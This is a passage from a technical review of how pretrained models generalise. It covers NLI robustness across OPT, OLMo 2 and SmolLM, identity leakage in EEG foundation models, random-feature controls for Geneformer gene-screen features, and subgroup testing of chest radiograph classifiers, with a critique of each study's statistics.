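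The largest OPT model beat the smallest by only 1.9 points on the home test, but by 7.4 points on both MNLI and HANS. On PAWS, the largest model was no better than guessing. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model did worse than the 7-billion one on every test, including the home test, so a developer would have noticed the problem before testing on other datasets. SmolLM, a newer model, has a tenth of the parameters of the largest OPT model but beat it on every test in the table except SciTail. Runs of the same model often differed by several points, so the smaller differences in the table are weak evidence.

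The researchers then tested whether doing unusually well on one outside set goes with doing so on another. They calculated effective robustness on each outside set at several points during fine-tuning, then correlated the results. For models trained on MNLI, the correlation between SNLI and PAWS was 0.78 for SmolLM, −0.57 for the largest OPT model and −0.86 for the smallest OLMo 2 model. Across all the pairs of test sets, the correlations showed no consistent pattern by model size, model family or training set.

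These correlations describe how one model changes during training. They don't compare finished models of different sizes, and they cover only one kind of language task. The accuracies in the table are more relevant to choosing a model size. Someone who compared the smallest and largest OPT models only on MNLI would have expected the larger one to do better on PAWS too, but both scored at about chance there.

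## Brain recordings and gene screens: what a frozen representation has learned

Some ECG networks encoded the recording equipment along with the heartbeat. Networks trained on electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, can encode the identity of the individual. If a person's recordings appear in both the training and the test set, a model can appear to detect a condition when it only recognises the person.

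### Detecting stress in a class of students

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Theory to Application*, fine-tuned LaBraM, a pretrained EEG network with 5.8 million parameters, to detect stress in 18 graduate students. The students filled in a questionnaire before each recording session, and the model predicted from five seconds of EEG whether their stress was elevated. The best balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was 0.90, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The researchers split the data by recording, so the same students could appear in both training and test sets.

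In *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, Lin, Wu and Jung (2026) split the same dataset by student. (Jung co-wrote both papers.) With this split, LaBraM and two other pretrained networks, CBraMod and REVE, scored between 0.43 and 0.50, no better than guessing. In this version of the data, 14 of the 17 students had the same label in every recording, so a model that recognised a student from the training set would usually get the label right.

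The split explains only part of the difference. Wang and colleagues' scores on four random splits were 0.90, 0.87, 0.87 and 0.67, and each test set had only about two recordings with elevated stress. The two studies also cleaned the data differently, and Lin and colleagues scored whole recordings instead of five-second windows. But even the lowest of the four scores was much higher than any of the three networks' scores on new students.

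### Why a split by person can still mislead

Splitting the data by person stops a model from recognising individuals it has already seen, but not from using a characteristic that patients in the cohort happen to share. Wong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CRCC*, describe EEGs from depressed patients and healthy controls at seven sites. At one site, staff recorded the patients in one period and the controls in another, so anything that changed in between, such as how staff attached the electrodes, would correlate with the diagnosis. At another site, they alternated patients and controls.

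The other five sites, with 339 controls and 296 patients in total, each recorded almost only patients or almost only controls. A model that recognised only the site would classify 630 of these 635 people correctly, including people it had never seen. This shortcut wouldn't work at the two mixed sites, which Wong and colleagues kept for testing.

Personal traits can have the same effect. If the patients in a cohort are older than the controls, a model can classify new people from that cohort by signs of age. High accuracy on these people could therefore come from detecting the disease, traits correlated with it in that cohort, or both.

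### Three networks and four datasets

Lin and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by examining the networks' features. They chose two datasets in which the label changes within a person and two in which it rarely or never does. In each pair, one condition has an EEG marker that earlier research agrees on and the other doesn't. The table gives the range of balanced accuracy across the three networks when tested on new people.

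| Dataset | People | Label changes within a person? | Agreed marker? | Frozen network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest or mental arithmetic | 36 | Yes | Yes | 0.71–0.76 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Alzheimer's disease or healthy | 65 | No | Yes | 0.75–0.81 | 0.77–0.80 |
| Rested or 24 hours without sleep | 36 | Yes | No | 0.54–0.56 | 0.48–0.55 |
| Normal or elevated stress | 17 | Rarely | No | 0.44–0.50 | 0.43–0.49 |

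Fine-tuning improved on the frozen features in only three of the 12 combinations of network and dataset. On mental arithmetic, a logistic regression using the strength of a few standard brain rhythms scored 0.85, above all three networks.

### Variance decomposition

For each five-second window, a network outputs a list of 200 or 512 features. Variance decomposition measures how much of the spread in these features comes from differences between people:

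person share = Σ n_s × ‖m_s − m‖² / (total squared distance of all windows from m)

Here m_s is the average feature vector of person s, n_s is that person's number of windows, and m is the average over all windows. Grouping the windows by label instead gives the label share. A substantial label share suggests that the features vary with the label. If the person share is large and the label share is tiny, a classifier could easily rely on personal traits, though this doesn't prove that one has.

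| Dataset | Person share, frozen | Person share, fine-tuned | Label share, frozen | Label share, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 27–30% | 45–60% | 1.1–1.8% | 2.6–9.7% |
| Alzheimer's | 46–59% | 79–82% | 4.6–6.6% | 5.2–13.3% |
| Sleep loss | 31–39% | 49–51% | 0.5–2.2% | 0.3% |
| Stress | 18–21% | 53–81% | 1.4–2.9% | 2.2–2.6% |

With S people and N windows, random features would give a person share of about (S − 1)/(N − 1), or 2% for the arithmetic data. Lin and colleagues emphasise that the real shares were 13 to 89 times as large. That multiple depends heavily on the number of windows, so it is a poor way to compare datasets. For example, the stress data have a smaller person share than the arithmetic data but a multiple about five times as large.

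The label shares should also be compared with what random labels would give. For 14 students, random labels would give an average label share of one thirteenth of the person share, or about 1.5%, and the stress features' label share is close to that. For Alzheimer's disease, random labels would give less than 1%, below the observed share, so the patients' features differ from the controls', whether because of the disease or something else.

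Fine-tuning raised the person share in all 12 combinations, by 10 to 63 percentage points. It rose most for CBraMod on the stress data, where accuracy remained below chance. The label share rose in all six combinations with an agreed marker and showed no consistent change in the other six. Lin and colleagues report a P value of 0.0022 for this contrast, but the 12 combinations come from only four datasets. If each dataset counts as one observation, with two on each side, the smallest possible P value is one in six.

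Part of the rise in person share might come from cross-validation. In a later test, Lin and colleagues pooled features from five separately fine-tuned copies of each network, with each copy applied to the people left out of its training. If the variance figures use the same pooled features, any difference between the copies counts as a difference between people.

Identity is also easier to recover from some recordings than others. *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026) matches EEG features to reference recordings of known people. Its identification score was 0.92 in the main test, but about 0.44 for a collection of children's EEGs and 0.20 for sleep recordings.

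### Erasing the differences between people

The second test removes the directions in the features that distinguish people, then checks whether the label becomes easier or harder to predict. Lin and colleagues used a method called LEACE, which makes the smallest change that leaves every linear classifier unable to identify the person:

x′ = x − W⁻¹PW(x − m)

W rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P picks out the directions in which people's average rescaled features differ. For k people, there are at most k − 1 such directions. After erasure, everyone has the same average feature vector.

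An invented example with two people shows how this can help.

| Recording | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 1 minus feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A, rest | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Person A, arithmetic | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Person B, rest | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Person B, arithmetic | 4 | 2 | 2 |

No single cut-off on feature 1 works for both people. Their averages are (11, 10) and (3, 2), which differ by 8 on both features. Erasure removes that joint difference and keeps the last column, which separates rest from arithmetic in both people. A classifier could find the last column without erasure, but it may fail to when there are few people and hundreds of noisy features.

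A gain in label accuracy after erasure therefore points to a shared signal that differences between people had obscured, while a loss suggests that the label signal overlapped with those differences. The table gives the change in balanced accuracy, in percentage points, for datasets where the label changes within a person.

| Dataset | Agreed marker? | LaBraM | CBraMod | REVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
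| Mental arithmetic | Yes | +12.0 | +6.0 | +7.4 |
| Mental arithmetic, second dataset | Yes | +4.2 | +4.4 | +13.9 |
| Imagined movement | Yes | +17.5 | +8.3 | +26.7 |
| Response to sounds | Yes | +24.2 | +21.6 | +14.4 |
| Sleep loss | No | +1.9 | +0.9 | +7.4 |
| Short-term stress (SAM40) | No | −5.2 | −7.3 | +4.6 |
| TDBRAIN | No | −7.9 | −18.4 | −0.4 |

The gains are consistent where an agreed marker exists. Lin and colleagues call the changes for sleep loss small, but REVE gained as much on sleep loss as on the main arithmetic dataset.

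Before erasure, a linear classifier identified people with 59% to almost 100% accuracy in the four main datasets, but afterwards it did no better than chance. A small neural network could still identify people from REVE's features after erasure, with 56% accuracy in the sleep data and 40% in the stress data, so linear erasure left much of the identity information in those features.

The gains don't measure how well a classifier would do on a first-time patient. Erasure used the average features of everyone, including people in the test set. In the arithmetic data each person has one recording of each kind, and once everyone has the same average, a person's two recordings must lie on opposite sides of it. The classifier only has to work out which side is which. A clinic with a single recording of a new patient couldn't make that comparison. The method also needs fewer people than features,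 or nearly so, which limits it to about 200 people with LaBraM's 200 features.

### Removing the aperiodic background

An EEG's power falls smoothly as frequency rises, with a few peaks on top, such as the alpha rhythm at around 10 cycles a second. The smooth part, the aperiodic background, varies between people and stays fairly stable within each of them. Lin and colleagues fitted

log₁₀ power(f) = b − χ log₁₀ f + peaks

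to each recording, where f is the frequency, b sets the overall level of the background and χ its steepness. They then divided the background out of the signal, rebuilt the recording and ran it through the networks again. If the networks become worse at identifying people but no worse at predicting the label, the background was carrying identity. If they become worse at predicting the label too, it was also carrying something useful for the task.

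Removing the background lowered accuracy at identifying people by 9 to 19 percentage points for LaBraM and CBraMod on all four datasets, but changed it by at most 1.2 points for REVE. LaBraM and CBraMod still identified people with 58% to 83% accuracy, so the background is only one of several clues to identity. The effect on predicting the label varied, with LaBraM losing 8 points on arithmetic and CBraMod gaining 7 on sleep loss.

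As a control, Lin and colleagues removed the peaks instead, and neither kind of accuracy changed by more than 0.8 points. They conclude that the processing itself didn't cause the earlier drop. This control is only partly convincing, because dividing out the background changes a recording far more than removing the peaks does.

The control also raises a doubt about the arithmetic and Alzheimer's disease datasets, the two with agreed markers. Those markers are changes in rhythms that normally appear as peaks, yet removing the peaks changed label accuracy by at most half a point. Either the fitted peaks missed much of the marker, or the networks used something else.

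### Probing each layer

The fourth test trains two linear probes on features from each of eight depths in each network, one to identify the person and one to predict the label. If the label probe stays accurate up to the last layer, this suggests that the network preserves the signal. If the label probe becomes less accurate with depth while the person probe becomes more accurate, the network is favouring personal traits.

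The person was easy to identify within the first two or three blocks of layers, with accuracy between 0.55 and 0.99. Label accuracy for arithmetic stayed between 0.69 and 0.78 throughout. For Alzheimer's disease it peaked early, at 0.78 to 0.83, then fell slightly. For sleep loss it stayed near chance.

On the stress data, label accuracy was already at chance at the first layer, between 0.47 and 0.49, and fell to between 0.36 and 0.42 at the last. The probe therefore gives no evidence of a signal at the first layer, although Lin and colleagues interpret the fall as the loss of a modest one. With 17 people, scores below 0.5 can easily occur when those left out for testing happen to differ from the rest.

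### Checking that people change in the same direction

For someone recorded in both conditions, the difference between the two average feature vectors shows how the condition changed that person's features. The last test compares these differences across people:

Δ_s = (average of person s during arithmetic) − (average of person s at rest)

consistency = average of cos(Δ_i, Δ_j) over all pairs of people

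A consistency of 1 means that everyone's features change in the same direction, which suggests the signal could work for new people. Near 0, the directions are unrelated, and a classifier fitted to one person is unlikely to work well for another.

For arithmetic, consistency was between 0.07 and 0.15 in the three frozen networks, which is low but can still be useful. If each person's change combines a common part with an unrelated personal part, a consistency of 0.10 means the common part makes up about a tenth of the change's squared length, so it is about a third as long as the whole change.

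For sleep loss, consistency was about 0, although another test found that features differed between the two conditions. A device calibrated separately for each person might therefore seem to detect sleep loss but not work on anyone new. Even in the person it was calibrated on, it might not be detecting sleep loss, because comparing people with themselves removes fixed traits but not differences between sessions, such as a cap placed slightly further forward on the second day.

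### A diagnosis that never changes

These tests can't separate a diagnosis from identity when each person has only one label. Each group's average is then a weighted average of its members' individual averages. The difference between patients and controls therefore lies entirely within the directions that erasure removes, so erasure deletes the disease signal along with the personal traits. The direction test can't run because nobody appears in both conditions. In the variance decomposition, the label's share of the variance is part of the person's share. Removing the background and probing the layers still work, but they only show where the information is and can't establish whether it concerns the disease.

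Recording the same 65 people ten more times wouldn't help, since each person's new recordings would carry the same label as before. Lin and colleagues conclude that researchers must check such features against independent physiological evidence.

Testing on new people from elsewhere can also help separate signal from cohort artefacts. If the patients in one cohort are older than the controls, a classifier that relies on age should do badly at a hospital where the two groups are the same age. Matching patients and controls on age within one cohort tests the same thing, as matching did for the hip-fracture model. Neither approach can rule out reliance on a trait that accompanies the disease in every population, but such a trait counts as signal here because it would still predict the disease.

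### Would a larger network help?

Lin and colleagues also claim that more capacity wouldn't help with either the stress data or fixed diagnoses, but they didn't vary the size of any network. LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE differ in at least five aspects of design and training, including how varied their pretraining data were, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size.

The failure on 17 students doesn't establish the claim that the stress recordings lack the necessary information, because there may have been too few students to learn from. If the information is missing, no network could recover it. For fixed diagnoses, a larger network wouldn't make these tests able to separate disease from identity, but it might still predict the disease better in new patients.

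*LaBraM at Scale* (2026) varies LaBraM's size from 5.8 million to 2 billion parameters, using three pretraining collections and 23 tasks. With full fine-tuning, average balanced accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points between the 5.8-million and 369-million-parameter networks. Linear probes showed less consistent gains. On the nine tasks left after removing those with known or possible overlap with the pretraining data, the changes under full fine-tuning were −1.3, +2.1 and +2.6 points for the three collections. Tuning may explain the negative result, since for that collection the larger network trained on batches of 96 windows and the smaller one on batches of 2,048.

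Most of these tasks put different people in the training and test sets, so the results count against a general claim that capacity doesn't help with new people. But both sets came from the same collections, so the evaluation was in-distribution. Applying the five tests to these networks would show whether the larger ones encode identity more strongly.

Comparisons of published EEG models disagree on whether larger models perform better. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*, found no consistent relationship between size and performance across 30 models. *EEG-FM-Compass* (2026) also found no clear relationship, and a network with about 2,000 parameters came second in its overall ranking. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OmniEEG-Bench*, found that larger models tended to rank higher under linear probing on 58 datasets. None of these comparisons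 varies size alone.

### Random features as a control

Larger networks often output more features, which makes it easier for a classifier trained on them to fit its data. A capacity-matched control replaces the learned features with the same number of random ones and repeats the whole procedure. If the learned features do better, the number of features alone can't explain the gain.

In *Can We Trust In-Distribution Success?*, Shoeibi and Yousefi (2026) used this control on gene screens, in which researchers turn down one gene in each cell and measure the activity of thousands of others. Geneformer, a 104-million-parameter network pretrained on this kind of data, turned each cell's measurements into 768 features. For each target gene, Shoeibi and Yousefi averaged the features over the affected cells, subtracted the average for untreated cells, and used the difference to predict how strongly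 the target gene's own activity had changed.

Predictions from the Geneformer features had an R² of 0.150 on 93 target genes held out from training. With 768 random numbers in place of those features, R² was −0.015, slightly worse than always predicting the average. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.138 to 0.192. The selection procedure chose a random forest for the Geneformer features and boosted trees for the random numbers, so the two predictors differed in model type as well as input.

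Beating random numbers is a weak test, because any useful information should do it. A second study, *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category* (Shoeibi and Yousefi, 2026), also compared learned features with the measured gene activity itself. Every model used four numbers that summarise the size of a cell's response, plus one further set of inputs. The table gives R² for predicting the overall strength of the response in two kinds of human cell.

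| Inputs added to the four summary numbers | RPE1 cells | K562 cells |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.727 | 0.578 |
| Random features | 0.659 | 0.542 |
| Geneformer features, shuffled between cases | 0.644 | 0.532 |
| Measured gene activity | 0.831 | 0.765 |
| Geneformer features | 0.836 | 0.794 |

Geneformer easily beat the random and shuffled features but barely beat the plain measurements. Two other pretrained networks, scGPT and UCE, also beat the random features but did worse than the plain measurements. Each model was trained and tested on different target genes from the same screen, although the title calls the evaluation external.

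The random features also measure how much useless capacity hurts prediction. Adding them lowered R² by 0.068 for RPE1, which had 1,612 training cases, and by 0.036 for K562, which had 7,320.

A capacity-matched control can show that a model's features contain information, but not what that information is about. Wang and colleagues compared pretrained LaBraM with the same network started from random weights. Average accuracy was 0.81 with pretraining and 0.54 without. But the same students could appear in both the training and test sets, so pretraining may have helped the network recognise individual students.

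The ECG size comparison could use a similar control. Researchers could expand the smallest transformer's features to the same number as the largest's, using random non-linear combinations as in the Waterbirds experiment. This would show how much of the gain came from a more flexible probe.

### A model that ranked new cases backwards

Shoeibi and Yousefi then applied their first study's models, trained on embryonic stem cells, to screens of RPE1 and K562 cells without retraining. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects.

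| Inputs | Predictor | RPE1 cells | K562 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer features | Random forest | −0.14 | −0.27 |
| Random features | Boosted trees | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Random mixtures of measured gene activity | Random forest | −0.16 | −0.26 |
| Geneformer features and four summary numbers | Random forest | −0.11 | −0.12 |
| Geneformer features and four summary numbers | Linear | +0.10 | +0.02 |
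| Largest change in any single gene | Linear | +0.23 | +0.35 |

The Geneformer features did worse than random numbers on both screens, because the model tended to rank strong effects below weak ones. Mixtures of the plain measurements failed in the same way, so the cause is unlikely to be specific to Geneformer.

The simplest predictor, a single number, transferred best, but it had an advantage. The target gene is one of the measured genes and may often show the largest change, in which case that number is nearly a direct measurement of the outcome. It is fairer to compare the two predictors that used the same inputs. Of these, the linear one did better on both screens, although its result for K562 was indistinguishable from zero.

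One possible cause of the failure is the number of cells measured for each target gene. In the training screen, the outcome was a statistic that grows with the number of cells, even if turning down the gene has the same effect. Its rank correlation with cell count was 0.71. On validation data, cell count alone predicted the outcome with an R² of 0.43, compared with 0.26 for the four summary numbers. On the new screens, Shoeibi and Yousefi calculated the outcome from fixed numbers of cells, and its correlation with cell count was close to zero.

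This could produce a backwards ranking. An average over few cells is noisy, so the changes in gene activity look larger. In the training screen, target genes with few cells would then tend to show large apparent changes and low outcomes, and a model could learn that large changes mean weak effects. That rule would rank the strongest effects last on the new screens.

Shoeibi and Yousefi didn't establish that this happened. They later tried and failed to predict cell count from the Geneformer features with a linear model, but they consider that result inconclusive. The screens also differed in which untreated cells they used for comparison. They compared affected cells with untreated cells from the same batch in the training screen, but with untreated cells from the whole screen in the new ones.

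### Fixing the analysis before seeing the results

The linear predictor's correlation of +0.10 on RPE1 was clearly above zero. Researchers who tried several predictors and then picked the best could have reported that the model transfers to a new cell type. Shoeibi and Yousefi had already chosen the random forest on validation data, so its negative correlation remained their main result. They had also decided to interpret the transfer test only if the learned features first beat the random ones on the original screen, because otherwise a failure to transfer might just mean that the features had never worked.

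In the second study, the researchers required Geneformer to beat the measured gene activity by at least 0.02 in R², both on average and in at least four of five training runs. On K562 cells, the average advantage was 0.029, with a confidence interval entirely above zero, but only three runs reached 0.02, so the result did not count as a success. The rule is strict, but they couldn't relax it after seeing how close the result was. They recorded these plans internally instead of in a public registry, so outsiders have to trust their account of when the plans were made.

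Choices made after seeing test results can affect scores as much as model size does. *LaBraM at Scale* uses test scores from one data split to choose fine-tuning settings. Its headline result, for a 46-million-parameter network, comes from the pretraining checkpoint with the best average score on the 23 tasks. That checkpoint scored 59.1%, while the last one scored 57.1%. This two-point difference is about as large as the gain from making a network 63 times as large.

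## Chest radiographs: testing each subgroup separately

The EEG tests examine what a network's features contain. Scoring a finished model separately on each kind of patient is a more direct check. Several hospitals have released large collections of chest radiographs that allow this, and two early studies of such images show how much we can miss by looking only at an average score.

### Pneumonia and pneumothorax

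In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a 121-layer network on radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUROC was 0.931 on test patients from both sources together, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone, 0.733 on NIH patients alone and 0.815 on patients from a third source in Indiana. The pooled score was higher because 34% of the Mount Sinai radiographs had a pneumonia label, compared with 1% of the NIH ones. Ranking patients by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, would give an AUROC of 0.861. A second network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the radiographs from these two sources.

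Zech and colleagues then changed how common pneumonia was in each half of the training data. When prevalence was 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on pooled patients and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on pooled patients and 0.641 in Indiana. However, *CheXternal* (2021) found that eight chest radiograph models did as well as radiologists or better at an outside institution.

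The other early finding concerns pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, reviewed the errors of a network trained on NIH radiographs. Many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The network's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. About 80% of the cases had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients already treated. A detector is meant to find untreated patients, whose condition can be fatal.

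An external test may not expose this second problem, because drains accompany treated pneumothorax in any hospital. Zech and colleagues point out that a model relying on this kind of clinical practice could transfer well and still be of little clinical use.

### Setting up the test

A subgroup test that would catch both problems has five steps:

1. Choose the groups before seeing any scores. Include site, device and treatment as well as age, sex and race. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used different makes of scanner, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33% of portable radiographs).
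2. Fix each model's decision threshold on patients outside the test set.
3. Within each hospital, calculate three figures for every group: AUROC, sensitivity (the share of patients with the finding whom the model flags) and false-positive rate (the share of patients without it whom the model flags).
4. Put an interval around each figure by drawing patients at random with replacement, perhaps 1,000 times, and recalculating. Each drawn patient brings all of their images, because images of one person tend to get similar scores.
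5. Compare groups within one hospital first, then among patients of similar age whose radiographs show the same view.

Each group's performance matters as well as the differences between groups, because a small difference, like a small generalisation gap, can come from a model that is weak everywhere. *FairLLaVA* (2026) points this out about differences between groups in models that write radiology reports.

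Nobody can list every relevant group in advance, and hospital records often leave out important ones. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives the example of groups defined by properties of the image signal, which no clinical log contains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for such hidden subgroups. One is for doctors to label extra subtypes in the test set, which showed that a hip-fracture model with 98% sensitivity overall caught 90% of subtle fractures. Another is for doctors to review the model's errors, which revealed the problem with chest drains.

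The third way is to have an algorithm group cases by the network's features, then look for groups with many errors. For pneumothorax, 17% of cases in the error-prone group had a drain, compared with 84% in the other group. On bone radiographs, the method largely failed to separate the known subtypes. As with the subsets that OODSelect finds, any group found from a model's errors needs testing on new patients.

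### How pooling two hospitals creates a difference

In an invented example, 50% of patients at Hospital A and 10% at Hospital B have a disease. A model has learned to recognise the hospital and adds one standard deviation to the score of every patient at A. Within each hospital, the model works equally well for groups P and Q, but the groups attend the hospitals in different proportions.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Pooled |
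|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in group P | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Patients in group Q | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| AUROC, group P | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| AUROC, group Q | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| False-positive rate, group P | 30% | 6% | 15% |
| False-positive rate, group Q | 30% | 6% | 26% |

The pooled false-positive rate is higher for Q because most of Q's healthy patients were at A, where the model flags more people. The pooled AUROC is higher for P because more of P's comparisons are between a patient with the disease from A and a healthy patient from B, and the difference in hospital helps the model rank these pairs correctly. Such pairs make up 54% of the comparisons in P and 16% of those in Q.

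On its own, the last column suggests that the model ranks Q's patients less well and raises more false alarms among them. Retraining the model on more patients from Q would be the wrong response.

### 117 models at two hospitals

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues ran this kind of test on 117 chest radiograph models in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (2026). For each of nine public image networks, they trained a linear probe for each of 13 findings, using images from six collections. Each model had one threshold for all patients, set to catch 80% of the positive images in separate validation data.

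Two of the collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, record race. MIMIC-CXR comes from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV, and CheXpert comes from Stanford in California. Their test sets contain about 74,000 images of 21,000 patients. All 552 Hispanic or Latino test patients were in Boston, while 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients were at Stanford, so a pooled comparison of these two groups is largely a comparison of two hospitals.

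For each model, the researchers subtracted the lowest group value from the highest. This difference is above zero even if the model works equally well for everyone, because each group's value contains some random error. To estimate how large this difference would be by chance, they resampled the patients, subtracted each group's original value from its new one, and then subtracted the lowest of these changes from the highest. The table gives medians across the 117 models.

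| | Pooled | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race difference in AUROC | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Expected by chance | 0.035 | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| Models with a significant difference | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Race difference in false-positive rate | 0.210 | 0.118 | 0.059 |
| Expected by chance | 0.030 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| Models with a significant difference | 117 | 107 | 54 |

Within one hospital, no model's AUROC differed significantly by race. False-positive rates did differ significantly by race for most models in Boston and nearly half at Stanford. In the median Boston model, the racial group with the highest rate had 12 more false positives per 100 radiographs without the finding than the group with the lowest.

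Lotfinia and colleagues warn that the pooled differences may be differences between hospitals. The false-positive rates support this, since the median difference was much smaller within each hospital. The AUROC results support it less well. The median difference in Boston was as large as the pooled one, but the difference expected by chance was larger because the groups were smaller, with only 325 Asian patients left in the Boston comparison. Some of the 40 pooled results may therefore have lost significance because the samples were smaller.

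A higher false-positive rate doesn't by itself mean that a model works worse for a group. Among Boston patients under 40, the median false-positive rate was 13% for Hispanic or Latino patients and 28% for White patients, but the models detected 50% of findings in the first group and 70% in the second. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, these figures imply an AUROC of about 0.78 or 0.79 for each group. The models would then rank patients about equally well in both groups, but the same threshold would be stricter for Hispanic or Latino patients. A hospital could change the threshold instead of the model, though Lotfinia and colleagues didn't test this.

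The differences don't seem to come from what the image networks learned. An untrained network with random weights had a significant race difference in false-positive rate for all 13 findings, and the median difference was 0.093, compared with 0.092 for the public networks. The difference also remained after pretraining on equal numbers of images from each race category.

Errors in the labels could contribute. The study counted a finding as absent if the radiologist's report didn't mention it. If radiologists omit minor findings more often for one group, a model that detects them correctly will appear to raise more false alarms for that group. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, asked two radiologists to check 120 labels from each of these collections. Neither radiologist agreed with more than 60% of the labels from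 either collection.

By contrast, AUROC differed significantly between age groups within hospitals for 64 of the 117 models, so the test can detect differences in ranking when they are large enough. Age also matters when comparing other groups. Within hospitals, AUROC differed significantly between types of health insurance for 59 models, but for none when the researchers compared patients in the same age band.

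### Why a non-significant result doesn't show equality

A test's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. A typical model's AUROC had to differ between racial groups by about 0.082 in Boston and 0.065 at Stanford to reach P < 0.05, even before correction for testing many models. The tests at either hospital could easily miss a real difference of 0.05.

Lotfinia and colleagues also measured the test's power. They shuffled the race labels among patients, so that the groups differed only by chance, then added random noise to the scores of the smallest group. The test detected the resulting difference in AUROC 25% of the time when the median difference was 0.042, and 64% of the time when it was 0.078. These simulations used the pooled patients, so power within one hospital would be lower.

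The correction for multiple tests lowers it further. It covered all 416 models at once, including 299 built on networks that the researchers had trained themselves or left untrained. With 1,000 resamples, the smallest possible P value is about 0.001, so either at least nine models are significant together or none are. A real race difference confined to a few models would not have counted as significant.

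The number of patients with the finding usually limits precision. The figures in the table come from a standard formula applied to an AUROC of 0.80, assuming one image per patient.

| Patients in each group, with and without the finding | 95% interval for one group's AUROC | 95% interval for the difference between two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 900 | ±0.053 | ±0.075 |
| 400 and 3,600 | ±0.027 | ±0.038 |
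| 1,600 and 14,400 | ±0.013 | ±0.019 |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many patients. In Zech and colleagues' Indiana data, only 39 radiographs showed pneumonia, so the AUROC of 0.815 had an interval from 0.745 to 0.885. Rafferty and Rajan report an AUROC of 0.682 for patients under 40 in PadChest, a Spanish collection, against 0.966 for those aged 40 to 64. But their PadChest test set had only about 130 images of patients under 40, and the score averages six labels, including pneumothorax, which had about five cases in the whole test set. They give no interval for the under-40 score, but it would be very wide.

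Treating images from the same patient as independent makes a test look more precise than it is. With shuffled race labels, about 5% of tests should have found a significant difference by chance. But 52% of the tests comparing false-positive rates found one when the researchers treated every image as independent, compared with 5% when they resampled patients.

To claim that a model does equally well on two groups, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher chooses a margin in advance, for example 0.03 in AUROC, and claims equality only if the whole interval for the difference lies within it. By the table above, two groups with 400 cases each are too small for that margin even if their scores match exactly. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used equivalence tests on chest radiographs to ask a different question, whether networks that encode a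 patient's sex, race or age more strongly also make it easier to tell that the patient was in the training data. In all 72 tests on CheXpert, the interval for the correlation lay within their margin of ±0.1. Lotfinia and colleagues leave an equivalence test of AUROC between groups to future work.

### Comparing a small and a large model in each group

Comparing two models can be more precise than comparing two groups, because both models score the same patients. Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) separate these two comparisons in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking for Skin Cancer Detection*. Comparing two models on one group requires a paired test, while comparing one model's results across two groups requires an unpaired test.

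Suppose a new hospital has 400 patients with an untreated pneumothorax, and both models have thresholds that flag the same share of healthy patients.

| | Large model detects it | Large model misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Small model detects it | 240 | 45 |
| Small model misses it | 25 | 90 |

The small model catches 285 cases (71%) and the large one 265 (66%). The models agree on 330 patients, so the difference comes from the 45 cases that only the small model catches and the 25 that only the large one catches. The small model's advantage is 5 percentage points (95% interval 0.9 to 9.1). Treating the two results as if they came from different patients would widen the interval to between −1.4 and 11.4, and the difference would no longer be significant.

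The comparison also needs the same count for patients without the finding. If the large model also raises fewer false alarms in this group, its threshold may simply be stricter there. The AUROCs on the same patients show whether its ranking is also worse. Each model size also needs several training runs, as in Zhong and colleagues' method for language models.

Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on radiographs in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*. They froze RAD-DINO, an image network pretrained on chest radiographs, and trained three classifiers on its features using MIMIC-CXR. The smallest was linear, the next had about 600,000 parameters and the largest had 38 million. AUROC rose with classifier size for all eight labels, for example from 0.791 to 0.812 to 0.855 for pneumonia. Performance differences by race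 and sex didn't shrink consistently as the classifiers got larger, but those between radiograph views mostly shrank.

Gupta and colleagues report each group's AUROC as a percentage above or below the overall score, which doesn't directly show whether any group's AUROC fell. A group that matched the average for pneumonia under the linear classifier would have a lower AUROC under the largest one only if it fell more than 7% below the new average. The largest classifier also received features from four layers of the network instead of one, so size wasn't the only change. All the test patients came from the same hospital as the training data.

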